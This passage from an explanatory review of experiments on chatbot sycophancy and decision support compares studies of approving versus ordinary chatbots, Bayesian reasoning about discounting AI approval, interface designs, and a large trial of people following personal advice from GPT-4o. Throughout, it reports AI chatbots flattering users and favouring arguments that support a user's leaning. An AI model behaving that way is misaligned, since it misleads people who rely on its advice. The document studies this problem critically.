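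The researchers measured sycophancy by which arguments the chatbot raised. They listed the considerations on each side of every decision and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot mentioned. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration to users whose leaning that consideration supported than to users whose leaning it opposed. Unlike the endorsement rate, this measure can detect bias towards the user without anyone having to judge who is right, because an impartial adviser would give both groups the same arguments.

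To see whether the chatbot made people more extreme, the researchers compared those who leaned towards a higher answer with those who leaned towards a lower one:

change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning high − effect of the chat on people leaning low

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. A chat with the ordinary chatbot lowered the answers of people leaning high by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning low by 0.103, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.216. Without a chat, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap.

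| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chat | −0.22 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic but still moved people away from their initial leanings. The more sycophantic one left them about where they would have been without a chat. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning. Only six predicted both that it would draw people together and that more sycophancy would weaken the effect.

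The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning, and people may learn more from those because they have already thought of the arguments on their own side. This explanation fits the results for tasks with a correct answer, where people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. That would be unlikely if the chatbot had only confused them into giving more moderate answers.

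The size of the effect is less certain. For the three decisions with only two options, any added randomness in people's choices narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. Many of the tasks were also unfamiliar economic games. The effect looked larger among people who had first misunderstood the instructions, although that difference could be due to chance. The chatbot may have helped partly by explaining the rules, which people don't need for a personal decision such as whether to move in with a partner.

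Conlon and Schwardmann also conclude that the chatbot improved decisions with no correct answer, because people felt more certain that they had chosen well. Greater certainty is weak evidence of better decisions, since the people whom Marcoccia and colleagues misled about film details also became more confident. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but apparently reduced errors less.

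### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chat, while Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot left the two groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, but neither chatbot left people more entrenched than they would have been alone. Without the no-chat group, Conlon and Schwardmann might have concluded that sycophancy entrenches people's views, which would be correct only as a comparison between chatbots.

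The approving models also differed in how strongly they approved. Cheng and colleagues told theirs to regard the user as justified and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. This gave the model little opportunity to offer the useful counterarguments that seem to have influenced people in the other experiment.

The topic also matters because a chatbot can explain an investment or a tax schedule from general knowledge, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. The other person's side is often the most useful thing it could add. It can suggest how that person might have felt, but it can't report what they would say.

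People may also have more reason to defend themselves in a quarrel. Participants in the quarrel experiments judged something that they, or the character they were playing, had already done, so an unfavourable answer meant admitting a fault. Those in the economic experiment were mostly choosing what to do next. This difference may matter more than whether the question is moral. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, and other decisions, but they accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

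Lastly, Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, most of them with money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and what they intended to do. The nearest equivalent in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is people's confidence that the best answer lay on the side they had first favoured. The ordinary chatbot changed what people chose but had no detectable effect on this confidence, so people can evidently moderate a choice while staying just as sure which side is right.

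A more decisive experiment would repeat the live-chat study of real conflicts with four groups: one with no chat, one using an ordinary chatbot, one using an approving chatbot and one using a disapproving chatbot. If people who used the ordinary chatbot felt more in the right than those who had no chat, the worry about everyday use would be well founded.

### Whether people prefer agreement

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users' preference for approval gives companies a reason to keep models sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no demand for more sycophancy. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, on scales from 1 to 5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this last difference could be due to chance. Their choice had a small chance of determining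 which chatbot they would get later, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

Both findings can be true if people dislike a chatbot that calls their behaviour unacceptable but don't want one that is more flattering than usual. A company would then have an incentive to avoid harsh criticism but little incentive to add praise. Participants in the economic experiment cared more about which model they got. They were about 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

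The setting may also matter. Praise is unhelpful to someone who is calculating a tax bill and wants the right number, while someone who has just argued with a sister may be looking partly for reassurance. Agreement and praise can also have separate effects. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI, while their attitudes to self-driving cars stayed much the same.

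To see how sycophantic companies' models are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

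These comparisons used ready-made messages that stated a leaning, such as "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount." AISI reports that models are less sycophantic when the user asks a question. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic. A user could try the same thing by asking "Should I send a substantial amount?" without stating a preference.

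### How much a chatbot's approval should count

A sycophantic adviser does not have to mislead someone who knows how freely it gives approval. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability after new evidence, shows why. For a plan that might be good or bad:

chance that the plan is good after approval = (prior chance it is good × approval rate for good plans) ÷ (overall chance of approval)

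Suppose a woman thinks her plan to open a café has a 60% chance of being good. Her chatbot approves of 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, so the chance that it approves of hers is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89. If it approves, her estimate that the plan is good should rise from 60% to (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ 0.89, or 64%. She learns very little from the approval because she would probably have received it even if the plan were bad.

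If she believes that the chatbot approves of only 30% of bad plans, the same reply raises her confidence in the plan to 83% (0.57 ÷ 0.69), even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

| What she believes about the chatbot | Her estimate after approval | Her estimate after disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| It approves of 80% of bad plans (true) | 64% | 27% |
| It approves of 30% of bad plans (false) | 83% | 10% |

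A chatbot that tends to agree with the user rarely disapproves, so the user should treat its disapproval as strong evidence. Even if she understands the chatbot correctly, her estimate should fall from 60% to 27%.

Over many such plans, her false belief about the chatbot makes her overconfident on average. The chatbot approves 89% of the time. If she knows its true habits, her estimates average 0.89 × 64% + 0.11 × 27%, or about 60%, which is the share of plans that are good. If she is wrong about its habits, her estimates average about 75%. The error grows if she keeps asking and treats each approval as independent evidence. Two more approvals would raise her estimate from 83% to 94% and then 98%, even if the chatbot was only repeating itself.

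In Cheng and colleagues' experiment that varied the source label, approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, which fits this account. People who see an adviser as objective expect it to criticise bad behaviour, so its approval means more to them. It may also be hard for people to tell which advisers deserve this trust. In the live chat, 7% of those who talked to the approving model described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one.

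Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that their participants may have learned to discount flattery, but their evidence is mixed. The chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, which could mean that experience helps. But people who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded no differently from anyone else. Knowing that chatbots flatter may not help people discount it if they can't recognise flattery in a particular reply.

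*Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to support the claim in its title. An ideal Bayesian is someone who always updates beliefs by the rule above. The café example shows that if such a person starts with accurate probabilities and knows exactly how the chatbot behaves, their estimates can't be too high on average, though some conversations will still lead them badly astray. Widespread error therefore occurs only if they start out wrong about something, such as how the chatbot selects what to tell them.

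The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the Stanford experiments and a mathematical proof from MIT as formal proof that sycophantic AI is eroding people's grip on reality. A mathematical proof can show only what follows from its assumptions, and experiments are needed to test whether real users reason and converse as the model assumes.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) combined a formal analysis with an experiment based on a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In Wason's version, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and propose other sets of three to discover it. Many guess that the rule is even numbers rising by two, then test sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets fit, but the real rule is only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 3 would fit too. A chatbot that offers only examples matching the person's guess makes the guess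 seem more likely to be right without testing it.

In Dewey Labs' *why does ai always agree with you*, a study of 557 people, those using standard ChatGPT did no better on Wason's puzzle than those using a chatbot told to be sycophantic. With an unbiased AI, 29.5% found the correct answer, compared with 5.9% with standard ChatGPT. Dewey Labs concludes that ChatGPT's default behaviour is equivalent to that of a bot designed to mislead, which is too broad a claim to rest on one puzzle. Mistakes in Wason's puzzle are unusually hard to detect, because people can keep finding examples that fit a wrong answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, a single overlooked consideration could be enough to change someone's choice, and even a flattering chatbot often supplied one.

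## Experiments that change the interface or the form of help

Labelling advice as AI-written, making a chatbot sound more like a machine and disclosing a bank's interest all did little to protect people. Other researchers have changed what the tool does. Their designs mark doubtful statements, have users reason before they see an answer, guide them through a task step by step, or replace conversation. Some also personalise the advice, and longer trials have tested this personalisation.

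Many of these experiments have no plain-chat arm, so they can't show whether the new design works better than an ordinary chatbot.

### Marking doubtful figures

An LLM builds its text from small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used these probabilities to colour the measurements in an LLM's answers about cars. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green. The 120 participants each made three choices between sport utility vehicles. The researchers used GPT-3 because the newer GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities.

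On the third choice, where the model tended to give a wrong figure for cargo space, 26% of people who saw plain text picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the benefit therefore came from the red.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both the second and third choices by asking the tool to compare the two cars. Its answer was right on the second choice and wrong on the third, but only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question on each. In the coloured groups, 5 of the 24 people who began this way on the second choice followed up, when the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third.

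Checking was unusually rewarding in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice, so a second query usually fixed the problem. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake. It can also assign a high probability to a false figure, which the two-colour version would then show in green. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research on programming in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting based on the model's probabilities. A health chatbot could similarly mark the kinds of statement that doctors most often correct.

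As in the first experiment, no participant used plain chat. The method also suits some questions better than others, because a measurement is easier to colour than a doubtful assumption that runs through several paragraphs, as may happen in advice to leave a job.

### Asking for the user's reasoning first

Reicherts and colleagues built ExtendAI, an investment assistant that comments on users' written reasoning. It affects what people do before they read an answer, whereas a warning affects what they do afterward. ExtendAI ran on GPT-4o and could point out, for example, that two funds overlapped. The researchers told it not to recommend particular funds, but their other assistant, RecommendAI, did recommend them.

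All 21 participants first built a portfolio from 31 funds without AI. They then revised it once with each assistant, in random order.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Increase in the number of countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
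| Said the assistant gave new insights | 52% | 67% |

The satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of decision quality, because the researchers invented the price movements that determined the results. Diversification is a better measure, since the imaginary client wanted it. ExtendAI increased the number of countries somewhat more, but the increases varied so much between people that a difference of 0.7 countries means little. RecommendAI did slightly better at balancing investments across industries. The researchers ran no significance tests, and their conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes is tentative at best.

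The extra time is easier to interpret, because people spent about half of their time with ExtendAI writing out their reasoning, and they examined more funds. Writing alone might have led them to examine more funds, but the study had no group that wrote without receiving comments to test this. It also didn't test plain chat, since each assistant replied only once. Participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred.

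Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effect*, tested a related design on house-price predictions. Their AI looked for flaws in the argument behind a user's decision and helped the user correct them. It reduced over-reliance more than traditional AI decision support did, but it required more mental effort. People who can get a ready-made answer elsewhere may be unwilling to make that effort.

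### When the chatbot becomes available

Another way to make people think first is to delay their access to the chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) with 393 people who played city council members. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants received seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

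A GPT-4o chatbot could answer questions about the documents. The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes for the task and randomly assigned them to have access to the chatbot for the first third, for the final third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about which documents to trust. They lost points for invented claims, repeated arguments and writing errors.

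| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Access throughout is the closest of these to plain chat. People who had it scored higher than people with no chatbot when time was short and lower when it was not, but each difference could be due to chance. Zhi and colleagues describe this as a reversal. The best evidence for it is in the last column, which shows that people who started alone gained much more from the extra time, a pattern that chance is unlikely to explain.

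Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also recalled the documents' main ideas less well than those who worked alone (2.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0), and they were worse at judging which documents to trust. The chatbot had shown them an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4. People in the Oxford medical trial similarly left out much of the useful material that a chatbot had given them.

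Late access had a different benefit, which was a more even mix of arguments for and against accepting the offer. People who received the chatbot for the last 10 of 30 minutes had a more balanced list than those who never had it, though they wrote roughly as many arguments. Eight people who had written only arguments against accepting added an average of about two in favour. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that chatbots help mainly by supplying considerations people have missed.

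Someone with an evening to think about a job offer could therefore write down their own reasons before opening a chatbot, while someone with ten minutes might do better to ask it right away. The experiment supports this advice only indirectly, because its scores rise with the number of arguments, and a person can list many good arguments and still make a bad choice.

### Leading people through steps

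Extra time to think may not help people who don't know what a good plan should contain. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological findings that people do better with goals that are specific and challenging but attainable, and with plans that tie an action to a cue, such as "If I finish work on Monday, I will go straight to the pool."

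In December 2024, 543 people in the UK each set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a phone app. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people write their own. The second led them through fixed steps without an LLM. The other three added GPT-4o, which suggested examples, gave feedback or did both. If someone planned to act "this evening", the feedback version would ask for a more precise cue, and it moved on only when the answer was complete.

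| Version | Specific goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 |
| Fixed steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| Steps and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 |
| Steps and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Steps, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 |

About half of the feedback version's improvement over the simple form came from the fixed steps, which need no LLM, and the rest came from the feedback. Adding only suggestions to the steps made no measurable difference.

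The scores partly measure whether the app followed its instructions. Raters gave points for a time frame, a measurable result and a clear cue, and the feedback version kept asking until people supplied them. The results show that an LLM can get people to include these elements, but the researchers did not check whether participants reached their goals. They cite an earlier study by Terblanche and colleagues in which people supported by a chatbot reached their goals about as often as people with human coaches, and more often than people who received only information.

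The full chatbot led to better plans than the simple form, but people's stated intention to act was significantly lower and their commitment was no higher. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that detailed planning may have made the effort involved more obvious, or that the chatbot made the goal feel less like the person's own. Lower intention could be useful if it stops someone from starting a plan they would soon abandon.

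None of the five groups used ordinary chat. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a goal may get feedback, but nothing makes them finish one step before starting the next. The results for ordinary chat could therefore fall almost anywhere among those in the table.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) compared a structured tool with ordinary chat. The tool, also called Criticality, divides an LLM's reasoning into parts that the user can edit, such as the goal, the assumptions and the likely consequences. It links each claim to passages in a report and marks whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. A student choosing a career could read that new skills take longer to learn than the system had assumed, correct the assumption, and change how much weight learning time gets in a table of options.

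Thirteen people each used Criticality for one document-based decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another. Raters who didn't know which tool participants had used rated the written reasons for decisions higher when they were made with Criticality, and participants often preferred it. This result is promising but preliminary because the study was so small. Criticality also writes a summary of users' reasoning, which may have improved their written reasons more than their decisions. Because it combines many features, the comparison can't show which ones helped.

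Before building the system, Chang and colleagues asked five professionals what kind of guidance they wanted. Four preferred concrete recommendations, one preferred questions, and none liked deliberately provocative challenges. People may therefore be reluctant to use designs that make them think harder, even if those designs work.

### Summaries during a search

In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) studied SERA, an assistant running on GPT-4o mini that helps people decide when they have enough information. Participants clicked to reveal one fact at a time about two options, such as two apartments, before choosing between them. They typed notes as they went, and SERA summarised the notes on request and asked what they still needed to know. One version of SERA gave the gist of the comparison, and the other preserved the details.

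The researchers ran two experiments with 54 people each, comparing SERA with no assistant. In the second experiment, SERA raised the share of correct choices by about 18 percentage points. It helped most when important and unimportant facts appeared in random order, so that people could not tell from what they had seen whether more searching would be useful. The gist and detailed versions led to about equally accurate choices overall, but the gist version had an advantage when the order was random.

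In the second experiment, participants also lost 3 points for each fact they looked at and earned 50 for choosing the better option. People with SERA looked at about nine more facts and lost 28 points by doing so, while their better chance of choosing correctly was worth only about 9 points on average. Participants could also earn small bonuses for identifying the most valuable facts, but SERA may well have left them with fewer points overall. Whether its help is worthwhile depends on what is at stake, since looking at nine more facts is easier to justify when choosing a home than when choosing a toaster.

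SERA summarised only what people had written down, so it could not introduce false facts unless it misreported their notes. An ordinary chatbot supplies much of the information itself. The experiments had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show whether SERA's narrower role is an advantage.

### Replacing chat with a display or a questionnaire

An LLM chatbot reveals information one message at a time, while a dashboard keeps all its charts and figures in view. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared the two in a study of 134 industrial decision-makers. Each participant used one of the tools to complete three increasingly complex tasks with manufacturing data.

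People found the chatbot less mentally demanding and finished the simpler tasks faster with it, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

This experiment did include a conversational LLM, but it was connected to factory data and its users were professionals. The same principle could apply to a person comparing three mortgages. A chatbot may be the quickest way to find one interest rate, but a table makes it easier to compare rates, fees and penalties. The person could use both, because a chatbot can produce a table and then answer questions about it.

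Symptom checkers replace open conversation with a questionnaire. In the trial by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, a good symptom checker helped people and an LLM did not. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an LLM and a structured tool for questions people ask about their own lives.

The questions may explain the difference, since a questionnaire can ask everyone whether a headache came on suddenly, a detail that one user in the Oxford trial left out. But the checker and the LLM also used different medical logic, so the result does not isolate the effect of the questions. Researchers could isolate it by comparing two versions of the same LLM, one that asks a fixed set of questions before giving advice and one that lets users talk freely.

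### A tool for real choices

Almost all of these results come from the day of the experiment, but *Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) examined how real decisions turned out. The paper studies a structured program of the same name from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning. The program prompts users to list their options, add at least one more, and consider whom they could ask for advice. It warns them about common errors, such as sticking with a plan because of the time or money already spent on it. Users then rate the likelihood and importance of each pro and con, and the program calculates a score for each option.

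The researchers recruited people who faced a decision, many of them about work, money or housing, and who expected to know within six months how it had gone. They randomly assigned these people to two groups, neither of which used a chatbot. The control group only described the decision, said how many options they were considering and named the best one.

At follow-up, the researchers asked 194 people how satisfied they were with their decision and how much they regretted it:

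decision score = satisfaction − regret

The decision score averaged 2.38 in the control group and 2.00 among the tool's users. The reported statistics are compatible with a true difference between almost zero and about 0.75. Most of the evidence for a difference came from regret, which was 0.84 in the control group and 1.04 among users.

Dropout makes the result less certain. Of the 917 eligible people, 381 reached a decision in the study, and only about half of those answered the follow-up survey (56% of the tool's users and 46% of the control group). If people with regrets were less willing to reply, the control group would look happier than it was. Sadurska and colleagues think a harmful effect is more likely than a chance result, but the evidence is too weak to show that structured tools make decisions worse. A large benefit from this tool is unlikely, unless the dropout hid it.

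The tool's users were more likely to say they had postponed the decision for too long. This could explain their regret, but the difference might also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among 13 survey items. Sadurska and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the regret, including mental overload and doubting sound intuitions.

Users' average confidence in their decisions had risen from 70% to 77% while they worked through the pros and cons. That rise alone doesn't show that the tool worked. The people whose confidence rose most were also happier later, but they may have had easier decisions.

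### A trial of chat and structure

In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through high-stakes personal choices instead of deciding for them. Decision Advisor is also meant to help people think, but in its trial, users were no happier with their choices than people who had received almost no help. A change like OpenAI's therefore needs testing against later outcomes. None of these experiments tested OpenAI's change.

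The table shows what each experiment compared and whether it measured how a real decision turned out.

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Plain chat included? | Later outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues: coloured figures | 120 | Same tool without colours | No | No |
| Reicherts and colleagues: comments on reasoning | 21 | AI recommendations | No | No |
| Zhi and colleagues: timing of access | 393 | No chatbot | Nearly (access throughout) | No |
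| Schimpf and colleagues: goal setting | 543 | Simple form | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues: editable reasoning | 13 | ChatGPT 5 Pro | Yes | No |
| Quan and Chin: summaries | 54 and 54 | No assistant | No | No |
| Figliè and colleagues: dashboard | 134 | LLM chatbot | Yes, with factory data | No |
| Sadurska and colleagues: Decision Advisor | 194 at follow-up | Describing the decision | No | Yes |

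No experiment in the table both includes plain chat and follows real personal decisions. A trial that did so could recruit adults who face a choice about work, money, housing or a relationship and expect to know the result within six months. Before assigning them to groups, the researchers would record each person's initial leaning and ask them to rank what they want from the decision. Four arms would separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of structure:

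| | No set steps | Set steps |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM | The person's usual sources, without a chatbot | A form |
| LLM | Plain chat | The same model, leading the person through the same steps |

The steps could draw on the designs above. People would list their options and write down their own reasons before the LLM commented and gave the best case against the option they favoured. People using the form would write that case themselves. The main comparison would be between the two LLM arms. Comparison with the form would show whether the LLM adds anything to the steps, and comparison with the usual-sources arm would show whether any of the tools is worth using.

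The main outcome would be satisfaction minus regret after six months. The researchers would also record whether people carried out their decision, how long they took to make it, and how well the result matched their original ranking. For decisions that affect a partner or relative, they could ask that person too. Some people in the arms without an LLM would probably use a chatbot anyway. The researchers should ask about this but still analyse all participants in their assigned groups, because people who break the rules may differ from those who keep them.

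A standard formula gives the number of people who must complete the follow-up in each arm:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. The Decision Advisor statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the decision score.

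| Difference to detect | Complete the follow-up, per arm | Recruit per arm if half reply | Recruit per arm if 80% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 184 | 368 | 230 |
| 0.26 | 392 | 784 | 490 |
| 0.13 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 1,960 |

The first row uses the difference found in the Decision Advisor trial. Two versions of the same chatbot may well differ by less than that, so 0.26 is a more sensible target. The four arms would then need 3,136 people if half of them replied, or 1,960 if 80% did. Paying people to complete the follow-up would therefore reduce the number of people to recruit. It would also reduce the bias from dissatisfied people dropping out of one group more often than another, which a larger sample can't correct.

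## Trials that follow people for days or weeks after the advice

The Decision Advisor researchers followed people's real choices for months, but their tool contained no chatbot. A few other studies have followed people who did get advice from an LLM, for five days to several months. These studies examined what people did next and how they fared, because trust and stated intentions predict both only weakly.

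### Twenty minutes of personal advice

The largest of these trials comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the trials on political facts. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 2,302 UK adults, chosen to represent the population. Each participant picked health, career or relationships and answered questions about that area of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, each person discussed their chosen area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

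The eight groups covered every combination of three settings:

| Setting | Half of the groups | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Minimal safety instructions | Instructions drawing on psychological therapies and goal-setting |
| Actionability | General advice | Advice the person could act on |
| Personalisation | No personal information | The person's demographic details, questionnaire answers and answers about the chosen area |

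This arrangement let the researchers test each setting using data from everyone who received personal advice. For example, they compared everyone whose chatbot had personal information with everyone whose chatbot had none, regardless of the other two settings.

People in the ninth group, the comparison arm, talked to the same model about their hobbies or interests. The model had no instruction to withhold advice, and it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The trial therefore compares advice about personal problems with a lighter conversation that also contained some advice.

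The researchers told all participants that the advice came from an LLM and to treat it with caution. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, so dropout is a much smaller worry than in the Decision Advisor trial.

### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. In August 2026 the researchers released a larger version of the study. According to studio pahoo's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on a Japanese website, the new version covers 6,474 UK adults and adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro.

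| | 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed personal advice | 75.6% | 75–79% |
| Followed advice from a hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice about health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Followed advice about relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Followed advice about careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |
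| Followed advice on the most severe problems | 62% | 64% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | Over 60% | Over 65% |

The 2026 figures replace the earlier ones. The rate for personal advice hardly changed, but the rate for hobby chats fell by four points, so the gap between them grew from 16 points to between 20 and 24. The larger sample probably includes the original one, in which case the two versions agree partly because they share data. The rates for the three topics are all lower than the overall rate for personal advice, so they must be calculated on a different set of people, but they are useful for comparing the topics with one another.

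Of the three settings, only personalisation affected how many people followed the advice. In the 2025 version, it raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. When instructed to give actionable advice, the model made slightly more suggestions, but people were not measurably more likely to follow them.

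Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed advice more often. So did people who found the advice surprising, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that chatbots influence people mainly by raising points they had missed. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between their overall measure of sycophancy and whether people followed the advice, although an exploratory analysis found that people followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them. They did not randomly vary any of these features, so the link with flattery may not be causal. People who follow advice readily may also talk to a chatbot in ways that invite flattery.

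### Serious problems and high stakes

People might follow a chatbot's advice so often because it concerns trivial things. To check this, the researchers combined each person's rating of how serious the problem was with an LLM's rating. They also had LLMs rate the stakes of the advice, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take.

In the 2025 version, people with moderately serious problems followed the advice most often. People with the most serious problems followed it least often, though most of them still did. The stakes made no clear difference to how often people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust how much they relied on the advice to the possible consequences.

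If the chatbot's advice was equally sound on small and large matters, people were right to follow it equally often. The trial had no correct answers to people's own problems to check the advice against, so it can't distinguish over-reliance from sensible use of good advice. The researchers also note that most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the results provide little evidence about decisions such as whether to stop a medication or leave a marriage.

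### What people mean by "I followed it"

The researchers asked people whether they had followed the advice, but did not observe them doing so. Some people may have said yes because they misremembered or thought the researchers hoped for that answer. Others may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

The number of suggestions matters too. In 20 minutes a chatbot can make several, and a person who acts on any one of them can truthfully report following its advice. If people are equally likely to act on each suggestion, and each choice is independent of the others:

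chance of following at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of following each one)^(number of suggestions)

Conversations about personal problems contained suggestions at a higher rate than hobby chats, so at least part of the gap in how often people followed advice could reflect how much they got, even if they took advice about hobbies just as seriously. For example, if people act on a quarter of the suggestions they get, someone who hears three has a 58% chance of following at least one, and someone who hears five has a 76% chance. This example is invented, but its two percentages are close to the actual rates for hobby chats and personal advice.

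This can't easily explain the effect of personalisation, because personalised chats contained suggestions at about the same rate as the others. Both groups also discussed the same kinds of problem, so they should answer surveys in similar ways. The four-point increase is much smaller than the gap between personal advice and hobby chat, but it's better evidence of what caused people to act.

### Well-being after the conversation

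Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, job stress and other aspects of well-being before the chat, straight after it and at the follow-up. The researchers combined the answers into one score. The table uses the 2025 data and gives differences in how much that score changed from its starting level.

| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
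| Personal advice minus hobby chat | −0.09 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Personalised advice minus hobby chat | −0.07 | 0.00 (could be chance) |
| Personalised minus non-personalised advice | – | +0.05 |
| People who followed personal advice minus those who did not | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| People who followed hobby advice minus those who did not | +0.13 | +0.17 |

If the score is scaled in the usual way, one unit is roughly one standard deviation, so all of these differences are small. At the follow-up, the plausible range for the difference between personal advice and hobby chat runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so a worthwhile average benefit from discussing a problem rather than a hobby is unlikely.

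The paper's abstract states that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, which is true only in comparison with hobby chat. In the larger version, studio pahoo reports that people felt better straight after both kinds of conversation, then returned to their earlier level within two to three weeks. The pattern was the same for all three models.

People who followed the advice ended up with higher well-being than people who did not. Readiness to make changes, or a tendency to give positive answers, is a more likely explanation than the advice itself, since either would lead people to report both more following and more improvement. Some of the difference was already there straight after the chat, before anyone had had time to act, and the difference was at least as large among people who had talked about hobbies.

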